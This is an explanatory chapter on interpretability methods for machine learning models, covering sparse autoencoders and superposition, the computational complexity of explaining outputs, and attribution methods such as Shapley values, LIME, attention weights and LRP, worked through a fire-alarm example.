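In an unstructured network, nobody names the concepts in advance, so researchers have to look for them after training. Barez and colleagues describe early language networks in which some neurons tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The rotated alarm network showed how this can happen when a network has as many neurons as variables. Superposition is another cause, since a network with more features than neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

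For example, a network could store three possible causes of an alarm in two neurons, using three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Cause | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt toast | 1 | 0 |
| Hot oven | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Candle | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer tests for a cause by multiplying the two neurons' values by the two numbers in that cause's row, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. If only toast is burning, the totals are 1 for toast and −0.5 for the oven and the candle, so the network detects only toast. If the oven is hot as well, toast and oven each get 0.5, so the network detects the right causes but at half strength. If all three causes are present, their values cancel out and the network can't distinguish this from an empty kitchen. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. No simple label fits the first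 neuron, because it is positive for toast and negative for ovens and candles.

This example was built by hand, and Barez and colleagues treat superposition as one of the field's core hypotheses. Many researchers try to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network trained on the activations of the network they want to understand. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual equations. The encoder turns a vector of activations x into a much longer vector h, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from it:

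- h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and training finds the weights W and biases b that minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values in h, multiplied by a constant λ, and it encourages the autoencoder to use few units at a time. Each unit of h is a candidate feature, and its column in W_dec is the feature's direction in the original network. In the kitchen example, an autoencoder with three units could learn the three directions in the table. For toast alone, it would turn on one unit with a value of 1 and reconstruct x exactly.

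But the training objective does not always favour the features that the network uses. Suppose toast and a hot oven often occur together at breakfast. The autoencoder could give the toast unit and the oven unit a value of 1 each, which reconstructs x exactly with a penalty of 2λ. If every unit's direction has length 1, a single unit for the combination would reconstruct x equally well with a penalty of only λ, because the combined vector also has length 1. The penalty therefore favours a "breakfast" feature, although the network stores toast and oven separately.

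A related failure is feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but arbitrarily fails to activate in some cases, where another feature activates instead. A "smoke" feature might activate for every kind of smoke except smoke from toast, because the "burnt toast" feature already accounts for it. *DECODE* (2026) points out that testing one feature at a time misses this problem, since each feature seems to have a single clear meaning. Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Sparse autoencoders may therefore produce several different sets of features for the same network, all of which still need labels.

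### Writing labels and testing them

An autoencoder can produce far too many features to label by hand, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. They give the model examples of text that activate a feature, and it describes what the examples have in common. Researchers often test the description by giving it to a model that was not given those examples and asking it to predict when the feature will activate.

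In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-4 in this way to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its label. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Superposition would explain why so few neurons had a good short description, but GPT-4 may also have missed some patterns. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide units that are easier to describe than individual neurons.

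*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more careful test of feature labels. For each autoencoder, it takes the 100 features whose removal does the most damage and 100 random active ones. Two language models, Qwen and Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions of the features and test the other's descriptions. The model writing a description is given up to ten of the strongest activations and five examples from each quarter of the range, because a label based only on the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. The testing model is given only the description and excerpts from other articles, up to 50 in which the feature is active and 50 random ones in which it isn't. The score is the probability that the testing model rates an active excerpt above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

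A label's score depends heavily on the choice of inactive excerpts. The label "kitchens" would score well on random excerpts even if the feature responded only to ovens, since few random excerpts are about kitchens. The paper therefore includes a harder test, in which the inactive excerpts activate another feature with a similar direction. In that test, text about toasters would show that the label is too broad. A high score on random excerpts means that a label is roughly right, but it doesn't rule out exceptions like the missing toast smoke.

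We can also test a label by changing one property of the input and checking whether the right feature responds. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched the autoencoders' features to concepts that people had annotated, then used pairs of synthetic images that differed in exactly one attribute. A feature that represents a bird's wing colour, for instance, should respond when only that colour changes. They found that autoencoders with more features could match the changes less well, so adding features does not necessarily make an autoencoder more interpretable. Language models may behave differently from the image networks they tested.

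## How hard it is to compute why a model gave its output

When the fire alarm sounds, people may want to know why it did and what would have kept it silent. Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing model classes by how much computation it takes to answer such questions. For instance, they call trees more interpretable than networks with respect to a question if answering it takes less computation for trees. This measure doesn't depend on whether people can understand the model, so replacing the names of the inputs with random strings would not change it.

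### Four questions about one output

Suppose there is smoke and heat and test mode is off, so the alarm sounds. The paper's questions, with the answers for this case, are:

- **Minimum change:** How many inputs must change, at least, to change the output? The answer is one, because switching test mode on silences the alarm.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. "Smoke and no test" is one, and "heat and no test" is another. No single value is enough, so the smallest reasons have two.
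- **Checking a sufficient reason:** Does a given set of values fix the output? "Smoke and heat" does not, because test mode could be on.
- **Counting completions:** If we fix some of the inputs, for how many combinations of the others does the alarm sound? With test mode off, it sounds for three of the four combinations. With nothing fixed, it sounds for three of all eight.

The answers depend only on the function, so they are the same for the rule list, the perceptron and the MLP. With three inputs, anyone can find them by checking all eight combinations. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many for a computer to check, so it needs a faster method. Whether one is available depends on the form of the model.

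Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, which here includes the size of the model. A problem is in PTIME if we can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if we can quickly verify a "yes" given the right hint. For example, if somebody names two changes that they claim would silence a large alarm, we only need to run the model once to check. For problems in coNP, a hint lets us quickly verify a "no", as when a single counterexample refutes a supposed sufficient reason. In Σ₂ᵖ, verifying the hint can itself require solving a coNP problem. #P contains problems of counting solutions.

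A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. The comparisons below rely on this and similar assumptions.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
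| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The decision diagrams generalise decision trees by letting branches rejoin, but no path tests the same input variable twice.

### Why the classes differ

For a tree, a computer can answer three of the four questions by going through the leaves. To find the minimum change, it counts how many inputs would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite output and takes the smallest number. The alarm's tree has two silent leaves. One requires test mode to be on, which takes one change, and the other requires no test, no smoke and no heat, which takes two, so the minimum is one. To count completions, the computer adds up the combinations covered by the leaves that sound the alarm. The leaf for smoke covers two and the leaf for heat without smoke covers one, which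 makes three. To confirm that a reason is sufficient, the computer checks that no leaf with the opposite output is compatible with the given values.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder because the computer may have to try many sets of inputs. It can check each set quickly, but 50 inputs have more than 10 billion subsets of size ten. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

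A perceptron avoids this search because each input contributes to the total separately. In the example, the total is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Switching test mode on would lower it by 2, and removing either smoke or heat would lower it by 1. Test is the most important input, and changing it alone would silence the alarm. To find the smallest reason, the computer fixes the inputs in order of importance until the output can no longer change. If it fixes only test, the total could still fall to −0.5. If it also fixes smoke, the total can't fall below 0.5, so these two inputs are enough to guarantee that the alarm sounds.

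Counting completions is hard for a perceptron because it requires counting the combinations of weights that reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues relate this to counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. An exact count is quick if the weights are small whole numbers, and a good approximation is quick for any weights. Neither is true of MLPs. Trees are easier than perceptrons for counting but harder for finding the smallest reason, so the two classes can't be ranked overall.

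MLPs are harder because they can express any logical formula compactly. A neuron that computes relu(1 − x) acts as "not", and one that computes relu(x + y − 1) acts as "and". A fast way to check sufficient reasons in MLPs would therefore also solve satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula can ever be true. One could build the network for a formula and try one input. If the output is 1, the formula can be true. If the output is 0, one could check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for it, meaning that the output is 0 whatever the inputs are.

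The results hold even for MLPs with only a few layers, so the classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification to show that, if the precision of the weights is limited and a further unproven assumption holds, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They don't discuss transformers, but the questions should be at least as hard for transformers in general, because a transformer can collect all the inputs at one position, as the alarm version does, and do the rest of the computation in its MLPs.

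### Reasons hidden in rules

The path through a rule list or tree can include conditions that weren't needed for its output, though people often treat the whole path as the reason. When there is heat, no smoke and no test, the alarm's rule list reaches "sound" at the third rule, after checking all three conditions. But "heat and no test" is already a sufficient reason. The absence of smoke is on the path only because the list checks for smoke before heat. Someone who took the whole path as the reason might think that the absence of smoke helped to set off the alarm.

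Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found redundant conditions in trees from several learning methods, in textbook examples and even in provably optimal trees. They prove that for some functions, every tree has paths that are arbitrarily longer than the reasons they contain, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without redundancy. They worry that unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

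A path can also leave out a reason. When there is both smoke and heat, the alarm's tree checks test mode and smoke and then stops. Its path gives the reason "smoke and no test" but not "heat and no test".

Removing redundant conditions from a tree path is easy. A computer tries to drop each condition in turn and keeps it only if the output could change without it. Izza and colleagues found that their methods for this take negligible time. The remaining conditions are all needed, but a different set of conditions may be a smaller reason. For example, a sprinkler might start if somebody presses a button or if there is both smoke and heat. If all three are present and the computer drops the button first, it ends up with "smoke and heat", although the button alone is a sufficient reason. This method can therefore miss the smallest reason, and finding that one is NP-complete.

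Sufficient reasons are also closely connected to the input changes that would change the output. With smoke, heat and no test, we can silence the alarm by changing test, or by changing both smoke and heat. A sufficient reason must include at least one input from each of these two sets, because otherwise we could change the output without changing any input in the reason. The smallest combinations that meet this requirement are test with smoke and test with heat, the two reasons found above. Izza and colleagues prove a general version of this connection and use it to list all the reasons contained in a tree path.

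Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that reasons are harder to compute for rule lists and decision sets than for trees. For these models, even finding a reason without redundant conditions is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP, even when all the rules are short. One source of the difficulty is the default rule, which applies only if every other rule has at least one false condition. Checking whether any input meets this requirement is another version of satisfiability. In a tree, by contrast, the path to a leaf directly describes the inputs that reach it. The alarm's rule list is easy to analyse because each of its rules has only one condition.

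Ordyniak and colleagues also looked for properties that make the problems easier. If a list has few rules, a computer can find the smallest reason quickly even when there are many inputs. Knowing that a small reason exists helps less. For a tree, a computer can try all small sets of inputs, but the number of steps rises steeply with the size of the reason, and the paper's results make a much better method unlikely. For a list, the problem remains hard even if the reason has a small fixed size.

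Some models take a majority vote among several decision trees, as random forests do. If there are many trees, finding a reason for the output that has no redundant conditions is coNP-hard, even if every tree is small. A person might be able to read each tree in such a forest and still have no quick way to compute why the forest gave its output.

### Reasons that hold in most cases or in realistic ones

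An exact sufficient reason can be too long to be useful even when the model is simple. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 binary inputs. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the output is positive if the total is at least 1,250. If every input is 1, the smallest sufficient reason is the first input and any 250 of the others. But fixing only the first input at 1 gives a positive output for at least 99.9999% of the combinations of the others, because in most combinations about half of them are 1, which is more than the 250 needed.

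Researchers have therefore also studied reasons that fix the output with a chosen probability. Computing the smallest such reason exactly can be even harder, because it combines a search with a counting problem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that Wäldchen and others proved a hardness result of this kind for models written as logical formulas. Subercaseaux and colleagues made the problem easier by allowing a small tolerance in the probability. Someone whose loan was rejected probably doesn't mind whether the bank's explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. With this tolerance, they found a fast method for linear models, while earlier work makes a fast method for trees very unlikely.

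Test mode being off is a 75% reason for the alarm to sound, because the alarm sounds for three of the four combinations of the other inputs. Smoke is only a 50% reason. "Because test mode is off" is therefore the best single-input explanation, although few people would find it satisfying. The calculation treats all combinations as equally likely, but in a real kitchen test mode is nearly always off and the alarm is nearly always silent.

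One solution is to consider only realistic inputs. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) uses a second model to decide which inputs are realistic, and a sufficient reason then has to fix the output only for those. For instance, if nobody ever tests the alarm when there is smoke or heat, smoke alone becomes a sufficient reason. But the computer now has to take both models into account. In the paper's example, a decision tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. For the tree alone, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason without redundant pixels. If a neural network decides which images are realistic, the same problem becomes NP-hard, so some explanations of a tree can be as hard to compute as explanations of a network.

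### One case or all cases

Barceló and colleagues asked only about single outputs. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* adds global versions of their questions. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines the output whatever values those inputs take. For the alarm, this set contains all three inputs, because each one makes a difference in some case. A fourth input for a low battery would not belong to the set if it had no effect on the alarm.

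| Model class | Smallest reason for one case | Smallest global reason | Is an input redundant in one case? | Is it redundant in all cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | PTIME | coNP-complete | PTIME |
| Perceptrons | PTIME | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| MLPs | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A reason is minimal if it has no unnecessary conditions, and an input is redundant in a given case if no minimal reason for the output includes it. Π₂ᵖ is the class of problems whose "no" answers can be verified in the same way as "yes" answers to problems in Σ₂ᵖ.

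For trees and MLPs, the global questions are easier than those about a single output. A single output can have exponentially many minimal reasons, from which no input can be dropped, but a function has only one minimal global reason. A computer can therefore drop inputs in any order and always reach the same result. For perceptrons, finding the smallest reason is easy for a single output but hard globally. Suppose we add a humidity sensor with a weight of 0.1 to the alarm's perceptron. Without the sensor, the possible totals are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding 0.1 never moves a total across zero, so the sensor never affects the output even though its weight isn't zero. With many inputs, it is computationally hard to find out whether any combination gives a total close enough to zero for one small weight to matter.

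Perceptrons and MLPs have the same complexity for both global questions in the table. By this measure, linear models are easier to interpret than networks when we want to explain one decision, but not when we want to know which inputs can ever matter.

### Causes, probabilities and circuits

Causal diagrams have no general advantage on such questions. The equations of a structural causal model can express any logical formula, just as the layers of an MLP can, so computing the minimum change or the smallest reason is also hard in general. In Bayesian networks, computing a probability can require counting. If smoke, heat and test each independently have a probability of one half, the alarm sounds with a probability of 3/8, because three of the eight equally likely combinations set it off. A fast way to compute exact probabilities in every Bayesian network would therefore also count the solutions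 of any logical formula, which is #P-complete.

Causal models can be used to identify what actually caused an outcome, meaning roughly what made the difference in that case. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, report that under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, identifying an actual cause is NP-complete if all variables are binary and Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general. They prove that a small correction to the definition changes the complexity, because the problem then combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with a Π₂ᵖ question. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses a later definition that makes the problem easier, and NP-complete for causes that consist of a single variable. The difficulty therefore depends on the definition of a cause as well as on the form of the model.

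To understand what happens inside a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) considers the problem of silencing as many neurons as possible while the rest can still produce the whole network's behaviour. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in NP or Σ₂ᵖ.

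Many circuit searches remove one part at a time, restoring it if the behaviour changes. Suppose the alarm's MLP has two extra neurons that both compute relu(heat), and the next layer adds one and subtracts the other. They cancel out, but removing only one changes the total, so the search keeps both even though neither is needed. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit searches with provable guarantees.

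Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that even if many of the other obstacles to understanding circuits disappeared, the task would still be computationally hard and no fast method could reliably approximate a solution. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, point out that many proposed uses of neural networks in science and society depend on whether circuit discovery is feasible.

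### From hard to compute to hard to understand

These results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete for MLPs, no method can solve it quickly for every MLP unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. A particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. Programs called SAT solvers solve many large satisfiability problems quickly even though satisfiability is NP-complete, and *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* uses them to check causes in models with binary variables.

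Verification tools have a similar role for networks. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays the same for all inputs within a given range, or to find a counterexample. Checking a sufficient reason is a problem of this kind, so the method of dropping conditions one at a time also works for networks. It takes one verifier call per input feature, or 784 calls for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* points out that a verifier can find the smallest global reason with a similar number of calls, while finding the smallest reason for a single output could take exponentially many.

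Each of these calls can itself take very long, because the verifier is solving a coNP-complete problem. Researchers have used verifiers on networks for robot navigation and wildfire detection, but those networks are much smaller than current language models. In addition, few answers from a language transformer are likely to have a short sufficient reason. For three words of a prompt to be a sufficient reason, the answer must stay the same whatever tokens replace the others, even gibberish. We could restrict the replacements to realistic text, but then we would need another model to judge what is realistic, and Amir and colleagues showed how much harder this can make the computation.

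The measure also doesn't tell us whether a person can understand the model. A computer can quickly find the minimum change for a tree with a million leaves, but no person could read the whole tree. The alarm's MLP belongs to the hardest class in the first table, yet anyone can answer all four questions about it by hand. In the experiments on following models by hand, people did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression, but the complexity results do not rank trees above linear models. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability depend on people and do not claim that theirs is the right one. They also note that their definition considers only the worst case and that the ranking depends on which questions one chooses. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), a survey of explanations based on changing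 the input, reports that the complexity is unknown for many combinations of model and explanation.

Barceló and colleagues present their results both as evidence for the common belief that networks are less interpretable and as a sign that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. The results can't fully support both conclusions, because each relies on already accepting the other. Somebody who doubts both needs independent evidence, such as an experiment on whether people understand a model better when a computer can explain its outputs quickly.

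The comparison also measures work relative to the size of each model, and the same function can need a much larger model in one class than in another. For example, a decision tree needs 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵, to compute the parity of 50 inputs, while an MLP can do it with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. A method that goes through every leaf counts as fast relative to the size of the tree, but the tree is too large for the method to be useful.

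## Scoring how much each input contributed

An attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, whereas a sufficient reason lists only inputs that together are enough to determine the output. Attributions are useful when many inputs each matter a little. Some attribution methods only need to run the model, so they work for any model class. But "contributed" can mean several things, and methods can give very different scores for the same output.

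### Scores from nearby inputs

LIME changes an input at random many times, runs the model on each changed version, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. Suppose the fire alarm sounds with smoke and heat on and test mode off. It would still sound with only smoke off or only heat off, but not with test mode on. If LIME uses only these four cases, the formula 1 − test fits perfectly, so smoke and heat score 0. If LIME weights all eight possible cases equally, the best linear formula is 0.5 + 0.25 · smoke + 0.25 · heat − 0.75 · test. The scores for smoke and heat therefore depend on how much weight LIME gives to cases far from the original input.

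Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes with a tiny change in each input. In the perceptron, the gradient of the total is 1 for smoke, 1 for heat and −2 for test. In the MLP, it is 0, 0 and −1, because D no longer grows once both detectors are on. The two models agree on all eight inputs, but their gradients differ because a gradient depends on how a model responds to values between 0 and 1, which this alarm never receives. A rule list has no output for half a unit of smoke, and a tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so gradients are of little use for rule-based models.

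Integrated Gradients compares the input x with a chosen baseline x′. It follows the straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the change in the input:

score_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

If the baseline for the MLP has every input at 0, smoke and heat score 1/2 each, and test mode scores 0 because it is off at both ends of the line. If test mode is on in the baseline, smoke and heat score 1/6 each and test mode scores 2/3. Both sets of scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the two ends, but each set is for a comparison with a different baseline.

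### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players who earned it. The best-known methods for computing them for machine learning models go by the name SHAP. We start with the model's average output, which is 3/8 for the alarm if all eight cases are equally likely. Then we fix the inputs one at a time at their actual values and record how much each step changes the average. The credit depends on the order, so we average over all orders:

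| Order of fixing | Smoke | Heat | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke, heat, test | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| smoke, test, heat | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| heat, smoke, test | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| heat, test, smoke | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| test, smoke, heat | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| test, heat, smoke | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

The three scores add up to 5/8, which is the alarm's output of 1 minus the average of 3/8. For a set N of n inputs, the general formula is

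φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S are fixed. The factorial factor is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) lists the properties that together determine this formula. The scores add up to the output minus the average. An input that never changes v scores 0, and inputs with equal contributions get equal scores. If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

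Even with these properties, the scores don't show what would happen if the inputs changed. Smoke scores 1/12, though removing it alone would change nothing because there is still heat. Removing both smoke and heat would silence the alarm, but their scores add up to only 1/6. Shapley values depend only on the function and on how likely each input is, so they are the same for the rule list, the perceptron and the MLP, which compute the same function.

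### What the scores recover and how fast

Attributions are easiest to interpret for linear models. The gradient of a linear formula is its list of weights, and a version of LIME for continuous inputs recovers the same weights. An input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For the perceptron's total, this gives 1/2 for smoke, 1/2 for heat and 1 for test. Additive models are slightly more general. They add up a separate, possibly curved function of each input, so an input's Shapley value is its function's value minus that function's average.

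Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, call this the recovery property, meaning that if the true relationship is additive and the model has learned it, the scores show that relationship. But the perceptron is additive only before it applies its threshold. Its yes-or-no output has the Shapley values 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24, so test counts for 5.5 times as much as smoke instead of twice as much.

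With 100 inputs, the Shapley formula has far too many sets to go through, but a tree offers a shortcut. A tree's output is the sum of its leaves' outputs, each counted only if the input reaches that leaf, so we can compute the scores leaf by leaf and add them up. If the inputs are independent, the chance of reaching a leaf is just a product with one factor for each condition on the path. The alarm's tree has two leaves that sound the alarm:

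| Leaf | Smoke | Heat | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, smoke | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| No test, no smoke, heat | −7/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Sum | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

The second leaf gives smoke a negative score because the presence of smoke rules that leaf out.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that fast exact methods exist for trees, sums of trees that predict a number, and linear regression, under two definitions of v(S). Baseline Shapley values take the inputs outside S from one reference case, and interventional Shapley values draw them from a distribution without regard to the inputs in S. The result holds even if the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, in which each input depends on a hidden state that changes from one input to the next. The leaf-by-leaf method doesn't work for a majority vote among trees because the result of a vote is not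 a sum.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute in general for the yes-or-no output of a perceptron or an MLP. The scores add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average and, from it, the number of input combinations that produce a yes. The results on counting completions show that this number is hard to compute for both perceptrons and MLPs.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) examines what makes SHAP values hard to compute for binarized networks, whose numbers are each limited to two possibilities. A computer can find the SHAP values efficiently if the network's width and sparsity (which depends on how many connections it has) are both fixed, but limiting the number of layers isn't enough. Large language models are very wide, so this result doesn't help with them, and people estimate the values from samples instead. In tests by Leemann and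 colleagues on transformers that classify text, a SHAP estimate based on 5,000 samples took about 12 seconds per text, compared with 4 seconds for LIME and a hundredth of a second for a gradient.

### Why additive scores suit transformers badly

Suppose an additive model scores film reviews and gives the word "perfect" a weight of 1.5. One copy of the word adds 1.5 to the score and three copies add 4.5. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer without information about word positions can't behave like this. The softmax function scales each head's attention weights so that they add up to 1. If a review is just "perfect" three times, each copy gets a weight of one third, and the average of the three identical vectors is the vector a single copy would give. The MLP after the attention heads therefore gets the same input in both cases and produces the same output.

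Extra heads don't help, because each of them also averages identical vectors. Extra layers don't help either, because all positions still hold identical vectors after the first layer, so the same argument applies again. The argument also covers models like GPT-2, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The only additive functions that remain possible are those that ignore everything after the first word.

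The proof requires the transformer to be additive for texts of different lengths. The transformer version of the alarm always has four tokens, so it can multiply the average by four to get the number of detectors that are on. Some explanation methods also keep the length fixed by replacing deleted words with a placeholder, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

Real transformers like BERT also differ from the one in the proof because they put a special token at the start of every text. Leemann and colleagues treat this token as an ordinary one, so the texts in their proof contain only copies of one word. If a fixed start token gets the same attention score as each copy of "perfect", the copies' share of the attention is 1/2 for one copy and 3/4 for three. The model could then in principle compute the number of copies from that share.

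Position information could help in a similar way. Leemann and colleagues reply that the MLP would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are too many texts for a network of realistic size to do this. Their argument isn't a proof, because a network that had learned approximate division wouldn't need to handle each text separately.

In their experiments, ordinary training didn't produce such a solution. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts made from ten words with fixed weights. The models had position information and, for BERT, the start token. On texts that repeated "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant however many copies there were, while ordinary two-layer networks roughly followed the additive rule. Such repetitive texts were very rare in training, so this test alone could be misleading. But a linear formula also fitted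 the transformers' outputs poorly on new texts of the same kind as the training texts.

Their replacement, SLALOM, gives each token t two scores, a value v(t) and an importance s(t):

F = Σ_i α_i · v(t_i), with α_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

F is the logarithm of the odds that the text is positive. A word's value is what it contributes on its own, and its importance sets its share of the average when there are other words. In one test, a BERT model gave 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To match the first three scores, an additive model must give the second "perfect" a weight of 0, even if it has separate weights for each position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM with equal importances averages −2.6 and 2.5, and predicts −0.05.

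To measure fidelity, the researchers removed up to ten tokens from real reviews and used each method's scores to predict the change in the output. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next-best method. The researchers also changed reviews token by token in the order of the scores and tracked the model's output. SLALOM did no better than SHAP on this test, which uses only the ranking of the tokens. Additive scores can therefore identify the important words in a transformer's input even if they don't accurately predict how much the output will change. SLALOM is limited because it ignores word order and can't give a phrase like "not bad" a meaning of its own.

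Interactions also cause problems for additive scores in rule-based models. In the alarm example, removing both smoke and heat has an effect that removing either one alone does not. Transformers differ because, under the proof's assumptions, they can't become additive even when the task is additive.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights take no extra computation to obtain, but they can misrepresent how much each input contributed. In the alarm's transformer, the only head that does anything gives each token a weight of one quarter in all eight cases. The cases differ in the content of the vectors that the head averages. Someone who read the weights as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the blank token mattered as much as the smoke detector and that smoke made no difference.

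Several papers from 2019, including Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned the use of attention weights. Other researchers tried to repair the method by combining the weights across layers or by accounting for the size of the averaged vectors.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a more successful way to use the attention weights. They learned a separate coefficient for each head, because different heads attend to different things. When a language model answered a question about an American football player's shortest field goal, one head attended to the distances of his three field goals, while two others attended to unrelated parts of the text. To learn the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of the text from many training examples, recorded how much less likely the model's answer became, and chose the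 coefficients that best predicted these effects. To score a passage in a new example, the method multiplies the attention the passage receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds the results.

This worked about as well as removing parts of every new text and measuring the effects, and it took several times less computation. Averaging the heads was often quite inaccurate. Attention weights therefore contain information about which parts of a text matter, but the researchers needed removal experiments to find out which heads to trust. They judged the scores partly by whether they ranked the effects of removals correctly, so their success with sums of scores is compatible with SLALOM being better at predicting the size of the effects.

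### Passing relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divides their shares among the layer below that, and so on down to the inputs. The total should stay the same at every layer, which researchers call conservation. In a layer of weighted sums, each neuron gets a share proportional to what it added. For the perceptron, LRP divides the total of 1.5 into scores of 1 for smoke, 1 for heat, 0 for test and −0.5 for the bias. Test gets nothing because its value is 0, although switching it on would silence the alarm. In the MLP, the shares of smoke and heat cancel out and LRP assigns the whole output to a bias. Unlike Shapley values, LRP scores therefore depend on how the function is written.

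This rule isn't enough for a transformer, because attention multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the vectors to be averaged. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the result is 2. A simple backward pass that multiplies each quantity by its gradient assigns 2 to each, doubling the total. Transformers also divide each vector by a measure of its spread, which causes a similar problem.

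*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares the solutions. Ali and others' extension of LRP treats the attention weights and the measure of spread as constants, so the value in the example gets the full 2. This leaves out why the model attended to that position. A later variant, AttnLRP, assigns 1 to the value and 1 to the attention weight, then passes the weight's share back to the vectors that determined it. Both methods conserve relevance in the multiplication, so conservation alone isn't a reason to prefer either one.

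To test them, Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They checked how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which divides up the output in a similar way but doesn't trace relevance back through the MLPs.

| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
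|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
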